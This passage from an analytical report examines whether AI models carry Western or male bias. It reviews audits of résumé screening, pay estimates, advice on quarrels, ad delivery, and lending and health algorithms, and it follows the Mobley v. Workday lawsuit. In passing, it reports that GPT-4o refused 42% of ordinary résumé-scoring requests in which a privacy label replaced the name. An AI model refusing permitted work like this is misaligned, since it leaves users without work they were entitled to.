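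These results count against the thesis as an account of all AI bias, but they fit a broader claim that models absorb whichever hierarchy dominates the text on a subject. An answer about Indian marriage may reflect the outlook of upper-caste Indians, and one about American careers may reflect that of American professionals. Unlike the thesis, the broader claim implies that a model's bias should change with the society under discussion, even if the developers and the training data stay the same.

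### Is a Western lean a fault?

Critics usually treat a Western lean as something to correct. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) asked what might replace it. They gave five models the World Values Survey and measured how closely the models' answers matched those of WEIRD countries. They then had other models judge whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

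They report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. The first row of the table uses a rank correlation to show how strongly a model's answers resembled those of Western countries in particular. The other rows show the percentage of answers that conflicted with each document.

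| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Western countries | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| South-East Asian charter | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

The results are much less consistent than the conclusion suggests. The gap of 2 to 4 percentage points appears only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most Western model, but its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's, and it had the most violations of any model under the South-East Asian charter. Despite its Western lean, it gave sexist answers, agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's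 responsibility.

The judging adds further doubt. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were among the models tested, and they also judged the answers by majority vote, although their verdicts matched human ones in 91% of a sample of 150. Some of the answers counted as violations were about facts. GPT-4 said that opposition candidates are prevented from standing "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although saying that something happens does not mean approving of it. All five models are also several generations old.

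The study raises a difficulty for anyone who wants models to match local opinion. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 answered "never justified", which Zhou and colleagues count as a close match with WEIRD countries. A model that matched the average answer in Tajikistan would be less Western and worse for women there. Narayan's warning about labelling equality a Western value applies here, since the people in Tajikistan who reject wife-beating hold that view as their own.

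Whether a model's lean toward Western values is a fault depends on what the model is used for. A researcher who uses a model to predict how Tajiks would answer a survey needs their actual views, including any she finds abhorrent, so a Western answer would be wrong. Someone in Cairo who asks for a story about a family dinner should not have to specify that nobody drinks wine. But when a user asks whether her husband is entitled to hit her, the average opinion in her country is not a good reason to change the answer.

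Many requests are harder to classify. A student in Shanghai might ask whether to turn down a job abroad to live near her parents. A model would be imposing a contested value if it treated independence as the obvious goal, and stereotyping her if it assumed she puts family first because she is Chinese. It could instead ask what matters to her, or set out both choices fairly. Researchers can't tell whether a model does this from its position on the Inglehart-Welzel map or an answer on a ten-point scale.

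## Whether language models favour men

Surveys of a model's values leave the "male" part of the thesis largely untested, because a model can share American attitudes to divorce and still treat American men and women alike. Matched-pair audits, which change only the signs of a person's sex, test it more directly. But they measure which sex a system favours, not whose outlook it has, and these can differ because a team of men could deliberately build a screener that favours women.

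Some audits find that language models favour men, more find that they favour women, and a few find both in the same model. The results differ partly because the audits tested different kinds of system, but more because researchers asked the systems to do different things.

### Ranking résumés and choosing between them

The best-known result in men's favour dates from 2024, when Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models. These models turn text into lists of numbers, and an employer can use one to rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those for the job description. When Wilson and Caliskan changed the names on the résumés, men's names did better in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Distinctively White names did better in 85% of tests, and Black men fared worst.

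An embedding model only measures how well two texts match and doesn't follow instructions about fairness. A name can change the match for reasons unrelated to sex. Rozado (2026) notes in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* that the length of a résumé and how often a name appears in text also affected Wilson and Caliskan's rankings. Some of the advantage could therefore be a side effect of the kind the statistical account predicts.

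Chat models often favour women over men. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025), An, Huang and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, each with a randomly assigned name, from 0 to 100. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed the penalty for Black men.

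Rozado asked 22 chat models to choose between two invented CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that neither sex had the better CVs. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favoured women overall, and together the models favoured women in every profession, although the result for carpenters could have been chance. Women tended to do better in jobs that more American women already hold (a correlation of 0.48), which matches a familiar stereotype about which jobs suit them.

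The order of the CVs mattered even more than the names. The models chose whichever candidate they read first 63.5% of the time. If women came first in half of the comparisons, we can work out how often a woman won from each position. Let p be her success rate when she came first and q her success rate when she came second:

(p + q)/2 = 56.9% and (p + 100% − q)/2 = 63.5%

This gives p = 70.4% and q = 43.4%. A man listed first was therefore chosen over an equally qualified woman 56.6% of the time, so the system would favour men if an employer happened to list them first.

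When Rozado asked the models to rate each CV alone, from 1 to 10, women's advantage shrank to 0.09 standard deviations. If the models had picked whichever CV they would have rated higher, a gap of that size would have given women roughly 53% of the choices. Women got 56.9%, so putting two candidates side by side probably strengthens the preference. The preference disappeared when he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which sex had which label.

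Gao and colleagues think the date of a model explains much of the conflict. In their callback audit, which covered race as well as sex, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The gaps in favour of women ranged from 0.18 to 5.80 points. Models that favoured Black names more also tended to favour women more.

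However, their case for a reversal rests on a single model from 2023, and audits disagree about that model. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. The two audits used different tasks and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. A model's date alone can't explain the conflict.

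*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for six combinations of race and sex with ratings for résumés that had no name. The effects followed no simple pattern and varied with the platform, the type of résumé and the group. In one human-resources test, for example, a version of Gemini penalised only Black men. Some of the gaps exceeded two standard deviations, partly because a model often gave nearly the same rating every time. If the standard deviation is only half a point, a one-point gap equals two standard deviations.

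### Telling a model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, and early tests suggested that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With these instructions, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet showed little bias on a bare résumé-screening task, but the paper also showed that the remedy easily fails.

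Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and location, a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors, or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

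Karvonen and Marks don't establish why the details matter. An easy test may hide a preference, because a model that would interview almost everybody has few decisions that a slight preference could change. Careers pages also often praise diversity, which a model may treat as a hint about what the employer wants. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' political answers similarly shifted towards the apparent views of the person asking.

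The reasons the models gave for their decisions were neutral, so asking for them did not expose the bias. Removing names did not always prevent it either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the college alone biased some decisions. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White.

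Hoffstedde and colleagues tried a fairness instruction in Japan, where women hold about 11% of management posts. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and asked five models, in Japanese, to score each one under 12 male and 12 female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. They also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, the opposite of what we would expect if the models copied Japanese employers. Hoffstedde and colleagues report the bias across all five models, but Llama 3.3 70B's gap was small enough to be chance. The résumés described American careers, which Claude had rewritten in Japanese, and none of the models was Japanese.

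Telling the models to ignore names and sex reduced the gap only to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Removing the names necessarily eliminated the gap, because the men's and women's résumés were then identical. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy label replaced the name.

Other instructions have done no better. Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models to explain their decisions or to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither instruction worked reliably, and asking for explanations made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anybody. Keita and colleagues told models to act either as a busy recruiter with no training in avoiding bias or as a senior expert with formal fairness training. The expert role narrowed the pay gap in seven of 15 comparisons, widened it in two and made no clear difference in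 the rest.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the numbers inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about men and for texts about women. The difference between the averages gives a direction that tracks sex, and they found another for race in the same way. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

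New activation = old activation − (p − m) × u

Here u is the direction, p is the activation's position along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if texts about women averaged 2 and texts about men averaged 6, every text would end up at 4. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5 points, even though the directions came from artificial examples and the test used real résumés. It also removed the bias that came from the colleges. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. But an employer can't make this edit to a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. The edit also wouldn't stop a model from marking down employment gaps, which more women than men have.

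### More job offers and lower pay

Language models tend to favour men when asked about pay. Gerszberg and colleagues gave models 120 real résumés and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models can't have been offering lower pay to make up for hiring more women.

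The overall gap was less than three cents in the dollar. The widest, for Mistral in consulting, was 11 cents. American women working full-time earned about 16 cents in the dollar less than men in 2024, but that figure compares people in different jobs, whereas the models received identical résumés.

Keita and colleagues ran the most detailed audit of pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version in both recruiter roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap appeared in every racial or ethnic group.

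These versions differed in title, pronouns and descriptions as well as name. A man might be "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead", while the woman with the same career was "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager". To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues also swapped the man's and woman's descriptions in 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary.

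| Model | Recruiter: male name, title and pronouns | Recruiter: male-coded description | Expert: male name, title and pronouns | Expert: male-coded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

\* Too small to distinguish from chance.

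The description raised the estimate in all eight cases, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four. The gap in the main study therefore overstates how much the models respond to a person's sex alone. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whatever the person's sex. But recommendation letters tend to describe women as warm and men as forceful. If real applications do the same, a model that favours forceful language will recommend lower pay for women even when their names have no effect. An audit that changes only the name would not detect this bias.

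Other tasks gave much weaker evidence of bias in the same models. Keita and colleagues asked each model to suggest ten jobs, and the lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. Chance could explain this, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped about as much as two lists from the same request. The models also described women in warmer terms when recommending them, but much of the difference arose because they repeated words already in the résumés.

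The type of question therefore explains more of the difference in results than the choice of model does. In the newer salary experiment by Born and colleagues, models also suggested lower pay for women, although the same models had shown no callback gap or slightly favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit. When ChatGPT invented résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, which also put them at a disadvantage even though the task involved no explicit choice between a man and a woman.

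### The wording of the advertisement

The wording of a job advertisement can also change the result. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download and run. They wrote 20 job advertisements with assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with cooperative words such as "supportive". Each model rated how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate, given no information about the candidate except their sex.

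Women's average rating was 7.53 out of ten for the cooperative advertisements and 6.72 for the assertive ones. Men's ratings fell much less, from 7.11 to 6.85. The jobs themselves could explain some of this, since the assertive advertisements were for jobs like sales strategist and the cooperative ones for jobs like patient care coordinator. But women's ratings still fell by 0.69 points when the researchers hid the job titles.

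Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women, which is true of the change in women's ratings. Compared directly with men, though, women scored 0.13 points lower for the assertive jobs and 0.42 points higher for the cooperative ones, so they came out slightly ahead overall. The models seem to have matched men and women to traditional kinds of work without favouring men in general.

Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in an advertisement lowered Black candidates' average rating from 8.45 to 6.25 and White candidates' from 7.16 to 6.16. Black candidates' average fell further, but White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of wording. Mistral was an exception, rating non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones when the advertisement stressed cultural fit. These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a real recruiter would know much more about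 a candidate, so the gaps may be smaller in practice.

### Who gets the blame

People also ask chat models about quarrels with partners, colleagues and strangers, where no employer or equality law sets the standard. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has behaved badly, such as by secretly listening to a partner's private recordings, and asks for an opinion. Each had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

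Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then checked the answers for features such as harsh words, sympathy and whether they put all the blame on the narrator. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 changed the direction of the gap in only 2.5% of comparisons. Human readers who didn't know the narrator's sex mostly agreed with the automatic ratings.

All ten models blamed men more often. The table gives the share of answers that put full blame on the narrator, for some of the models and for the average of all ten.

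| Model | Partner conflicts: man | Partner conflicts: woman | Public conflicts: man | Public conflicts: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Average of all ten | 82.8% | 59.8% | 69.1% | 62.8% |

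The gap was 23 percentage points in conflicts between partners and only about six in public ones. Si and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily explain bad behaviour in a relationship as insecurity or poor communication. But the scenarios also differ in design. Only the narrator's sex changes in the public conflicts, while the injured person's sex changes too in the partner conflicts, because the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women who have been wronged, or both.

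Test cases about same-sex couples would help separate these explanations. If the models judge men more harshly, a man who wrongs his boyfriend should get more blame than a woman who wrongs her girlfriend. If they mainly protect women, the woman should get more.

A model might also judge men more harshly because men's violence towards their partners more often causes serious injury. The evidence from the scenarios is mixed. Scenarios with mild violence or physical coercion produced the largest gap in harsh language but the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points. The largest gap in full blame, 26 points, was for invasions of privacy, where physical strength matters least.

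### Protectiveness as an old stereotype

Leniency towards women can be consistent with a male-dominated outlook, because protectiveness towards them has long been part of it. In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, which treats women as rivals or manipulators, from benevolent sexism, which treats them as warm, pure and in need of men's protection. Benevolent sexism sounds flattering but treats women as less capable of looking after themselves. Someone who holds this view might excuse a woman's bad behaviour because he doesn't regard her as fully responsible for it.

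On this reading, the blame gap and the pay gap could have the same explanation. A model might associate men with action, and so treat them as deserving both higher salaries and harsher criticism, while associating women with feelings that need explaining. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that women got more sympathy and men more instruction. Keita and colleagues' finding about warm language adds little support, because the gap between the male and female versions mostly reflected the different descriptions the researchers had put in them.

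Benevolent sexism explains the hiring results less well. It should help women mainly in traditional roles, but in the Japanese study, women's advantage was about as large for finance managers and doctors as for secretaries and nurses. Protectiveness towards women also gives no reason to prefer Black applicants, yet in Gao and colleagues' audit, the preference for women and the preference for Black applicants tended to go together. A general effort to avoid discrimination, carried too far, explains these results better. Leniency in quarrels and preference in hiring may have different causes.

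If supporters of the thesis count both harshness and leniency towards women as evidence of a male outlook, the thesis again fits any result. They could avoid this by predicting which women a model will favour. Benevolent sexism implies, for example, that a model will be more lenient towards a woman who neglects her job for her children than towards one who neglects her children for her job. If the leniency comes from an effort to avoid discrimination, there is no reason to expect that difference.

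Even if the models have absorbed benevolent sexism, it may not be specifically Western or male. Glick, Fiske and colleagues found benevolent sexism in all 19 countries they surveyed in 2000, and women accepted it far more readily than hostile sexism. The gap in blame for partner conflicts also averaged about 23 points for both the four American models and the six Chinese ones.

### What fine-tuning might explain

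Many of these researchers suspect that models learn old patterns of discrimination from their training data, and that developers then overcorrect during fine-tuning, causing the preference for women. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the finished models they compared also differ in many other ways. Hoffstedde and colleagues found larger gaps in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini than in DeepSeek and Llama, and suggest that the first three had more of this fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their design can't establish the cause, and Rozado doesn't settle the question either.

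Si and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing a small Qwen model before and after fine-tuning. In partner conflicts, the original model put full blame on men in 19.3% of answers and on women in 11.8%, a gap of 7.5 points. In the version tuned to follow instructions, those figures rose to 48.9% and 23.3%, and the gap widened to 25.6 points.

Some of that growth came from the tuned model blaming everyone more. Men got full blame 1.6 times as often as women before tuning and 2.1 times as often afterwards, so the ratio grew less than the gap in points. In public conflicts, the gap grew only from 9.9 to 12.9 points. The result also comes from one small model, and models without fine-tuning often fail to answer the question. Copies of open models such as Olmo 3, saved during training, would allow a better test. If overshooting is the cause, the preference for women in hiring should appear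 only in the later copies.

By December 2026, the leading chat models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and none of these audits covers them. The audits with the newest models, by Gao and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, include some from spring 2026, about eight or nine months earlier. Rozado's models date mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026, but their newest OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, came out in July 2024, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, which they also tested. Gerszberg and colleagues' article also appeared in 2026, but it is based on a 2024 master's thesis and tests models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. The evidence on pay is therefore generally older than the evidence on callbacks and blame, though Born and colleagues found a pay gap in GPT-5.4-mini, which came out in March 2026.

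## Discriminatory outcomes in systems that were put to use

Résumé audits use invented applicants, so they don't show that any real person was denied a job. Systems that have ranked, flagged or rejected real people provide better evidence of harm, but its cause is often harder to establish because companies and agencies hold the records and seldom let outsiders run experiments. Courts and regulators can demand those records, but before trial a lawsuit consists mostly of allegations.

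### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon set up a team to build software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters revealed the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company realised that the software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

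Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that selects résumés similar to those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the existing workforce. Dastin does not report exactly what Amazon's models predicted. If the models selected résumés similar to past ones, the shortage of women among past applicants could explain the penalty, even if Amazon's managers had always judged women fairly. If the models predicted who got hired, they may also have copied the managers' prejudices.

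Under either explanation, software built from records dominated by men disadvantaged women, which supports the composition and transmission claims. This is weaker evidence that the software had a male outlook, because the same method applied to applications for nursing jobs would probably have favoured words more common on women's résumés.

Nobody has shown that a woman lost a job because of Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Engineers corrected how the models treated the particular terms they had found, but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its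 results were almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

### Who sees a job advertisement

People can also miss out on a job because they never see the advertisement. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for several kinds of job and targeted them all at the same audience. Facebook's software then determined who in that audience saw each one. The people who saw advertisements for lumber jobs were 90% men, those who saw advertisements for supermarket cashiers were 85% women, and those who saw advertisements for taxi jobs were 75% Black.

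Facebook's software used the content of an advertisement to predict who would be interested, so these differences could arise even if men had not clicked more on the lumber jobs. The researchers tested this by making some pictures almost transparent, so that people could not see them but software could still read them. Facebook continued to deliver the advertisements according to the hidden pictures.

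*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements, so that different qualifications could not justify a gap between men and women in who saw them. The ads were for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and Instacart, where drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a higher proportion of men than it did the Instacart ad, but LinkedIn did not.

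Two European equality bodies have since ruled on Facebook's job advertisements, after complaints by the campaign group Global Witness and women's rights organisations. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on grounds of sex. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights found that the advertising system amounted to indirect discrimination, the European equivalent of disparate impact. Meta disagreed with the French decision. The findings are official, but neither body is a court or can force Meta to change the system.

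The harm falls on both sexes, since men miss advertisements for receptionists and women miss those for mechanics. The software learns from the behaviour of both sexes and reproduces an existing division of labour, which women's clicks may reinforce as much as men's do.

Unequal outcomes sometimes come from advertising prices rather than beliefs about work. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it. They traced the gap to the price of advertising. Other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system designed to get the most views for the money shows the advertisement to more men.

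### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, a California company, sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that the tools disadvantage Black people, women, people over 40 and disabled people. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI therefore favors applicants who resemble current employees. Workday denies this.

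One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes two others. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday told ITPro that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", and that customers control their own hiring.

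Even if the software never reads a person's race or age, other details can reveal them. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. But the chat models they tested generally favoured Black candidates, and Workday's tools are different software. HR Dive (2026) reports that another plaintiff, who has had cancer and has asthma, alleges that the tools used gaps in employment and medical leave, which are common among people with such conditions.

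Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco has made several rulings, but none of them decides whether the tools discriminate.

| Date | What happened | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims | The allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue |
| 16 May 2025 | Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group | The plaintiffs could notify other applicants |
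| 6 March 2026 | Lin ruled that applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, but dismissed one disability claim and some Californian claims | The age claim had a legal basis, and the plaintiffs could revise the dismissed claims |
| June 2026 | Lin allowed claims under Californian law | Workday could face these claims over applicants outside California |
| 14 September 2026 | The plaintiffs asked to represent wider groups in a class action | Undecided |
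| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group | Undecided |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the May 2025 ruling, explains that the standard at that stage is close to plausibility and that the only consequence is a notice to people who may wish to join. It is not a finding against Workday. To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. The June ruling, which People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) describes, is not a finding against Workday either, because it concerns which laws apply.

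More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether or not the employer had turned on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had and nearly 500 had not.

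That comparison is weaker than it looks because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have usually had many, so we would expect their accounts of both groups of employers to be similar. A better test would compare rejection rates by age for all applicants to the same employer before and after it turned the feature on.

Mobley's rejections do not prove much by themselves either. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 0.04% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row (0.924¹⁰⁰). But someone applying for competitive jobs, with a 2% chance of an offer each time, would have about a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections (0.98¹⁰⁰).

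Lin will hear both pending motions on 9 March 2027. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not fit the thesis well, because the claim that has progressed furthest concerns age discrimination and probably covers many white men.

### Would people have done better?

A biased tool can still improve on the people it replaces or advises. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested this with a real vacancy for a web developer in the United States. The 726 people who expressed interest, 76% of them men, were invited to answer five interview questions in writing. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that AI would assess their answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would.

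| | Told that people would assess them | Told that AI would assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Women who finished the application | 51.6% | 69.4% |
| Men who finished the application | 60.4% | 47.7% |
| Women's share of finished applications | 22% | 29% |

Women were more likely to finish when they expected AI to assess them, and men were less likely to. Women's share rose from 22% to 29% as a result, though in a sample of this size the rise could be due to chance. In a separate survey of American technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human assessors than from AI. The women had no information about how fair this tool was, so they may have been responding to AI's reputation for fairness. After years of news about biased hiring software, women might respond differently now than they did in the winter of 2021–22.

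Avery and colleagues then paid 507 people in the American technology industry, most of whom had hiring experience, to rate some of the applicants from 0 to 100. Evaluators who saw applicants' first names gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared among evaluators who didn't see the names. A third group saw the names together with a score from commercial AI software, which had rated men and women about equally. The gap in this group was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

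The AI scores made the most difference to evaluators who thought men were better at web development. Without the scores, these evaluators rated women 5.6 points below men. With them, they rated women and men about equally. Across all evaluators, the average gap was also smaller with the scores, but the reduction could be due to chance. Among the highest ratings, where an employer would choose whom to interview, the improvement was larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

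The experiment also offers a rare comparison of male and female evaluators. Without AI scores, men rated women 3.2 points below men with similar backgrounds. Women rated them 1.0 point lower, a gap indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the thesis, but the study was too small to establish that male and female evaluators differed.

Avery and colleagues estimated that using AI at both stages would raise women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile of ratings by 160%, although women would still be a minority there. They also calculated that the software would have to be about 25% biased against women to leave them worse off than human assessment did, and even then only among the very top candidates. This calculation assumes that evaluators would keep trusting a biased score and that women would keep applying.

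The study shows that AI can reduce bias against women when its own scores have no gender gap. It doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because nobody measured how well the applicants could build websites. Hiding applicants' names also removed the gap in ratings and is much simpler.

### Credit limits and risk scores

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination, as men and women with similar credit records had received similar terms.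 The department explained that many couples expect the same limit because they share their money, but lenders assess each person's credit history separately. It also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

A few striking examples gave a misleading picture of how the bank treated women. But comparing people with similar credit records cannot show whether those records understate how reliably women repay. A wife who has always used a card in her husband's name may have little credit history and still be a safe borrower.

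To detect whether a lending model overstates a group's risk, investigators need to compare predicted risk with actual repayment. *How AI Fails Women* (Gender Equity Policy Institute, 2026) cites a major American online lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier than their repayments justified. The lender could therefore charge women too much even if it treated everyone with the same score identically.

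The institute describes the same kind of error in criminal justice. In studies of two tools that predict reoffending, police rearrested women less often than men with the same score, so the tools overstated women's risk. The institute says developers built and tested such tools mainly on men. As in the cut-off example, the problem arises because women are a small minority of people in the criminal justice system.

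Taking sex into account would correct the error but would also mean treating men and women differently. Eric Loomis, a man sentenced in Wisconsin, objected that a risk tool called COMPAS had considered his sex. The state's supreme court rejected his argument in 2016, reasoning that considering sex made the predictions more accurate.

The institute thinks these harms share a source in "the data and records of a gender unequal world". Its view is close to the thesis but doesn't include a claim about how Western men think. The institute also recognises that the harms need different remedies, such as more representative data for one system and a new target for another.

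### Medical spending as a measure of need

American hospitals use software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as help from a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used system. They compared the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for its extra-care programme. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach that threshold, where they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

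The score did not include race, and it predicted future medical spending, the outcome its developers had chosen, about equally well for Black and white patients. But spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A system that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need.

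The researchers tested the explanation by training new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted spending and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of chronic conditions. The developer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and spending, which reduced the bias by 84%.

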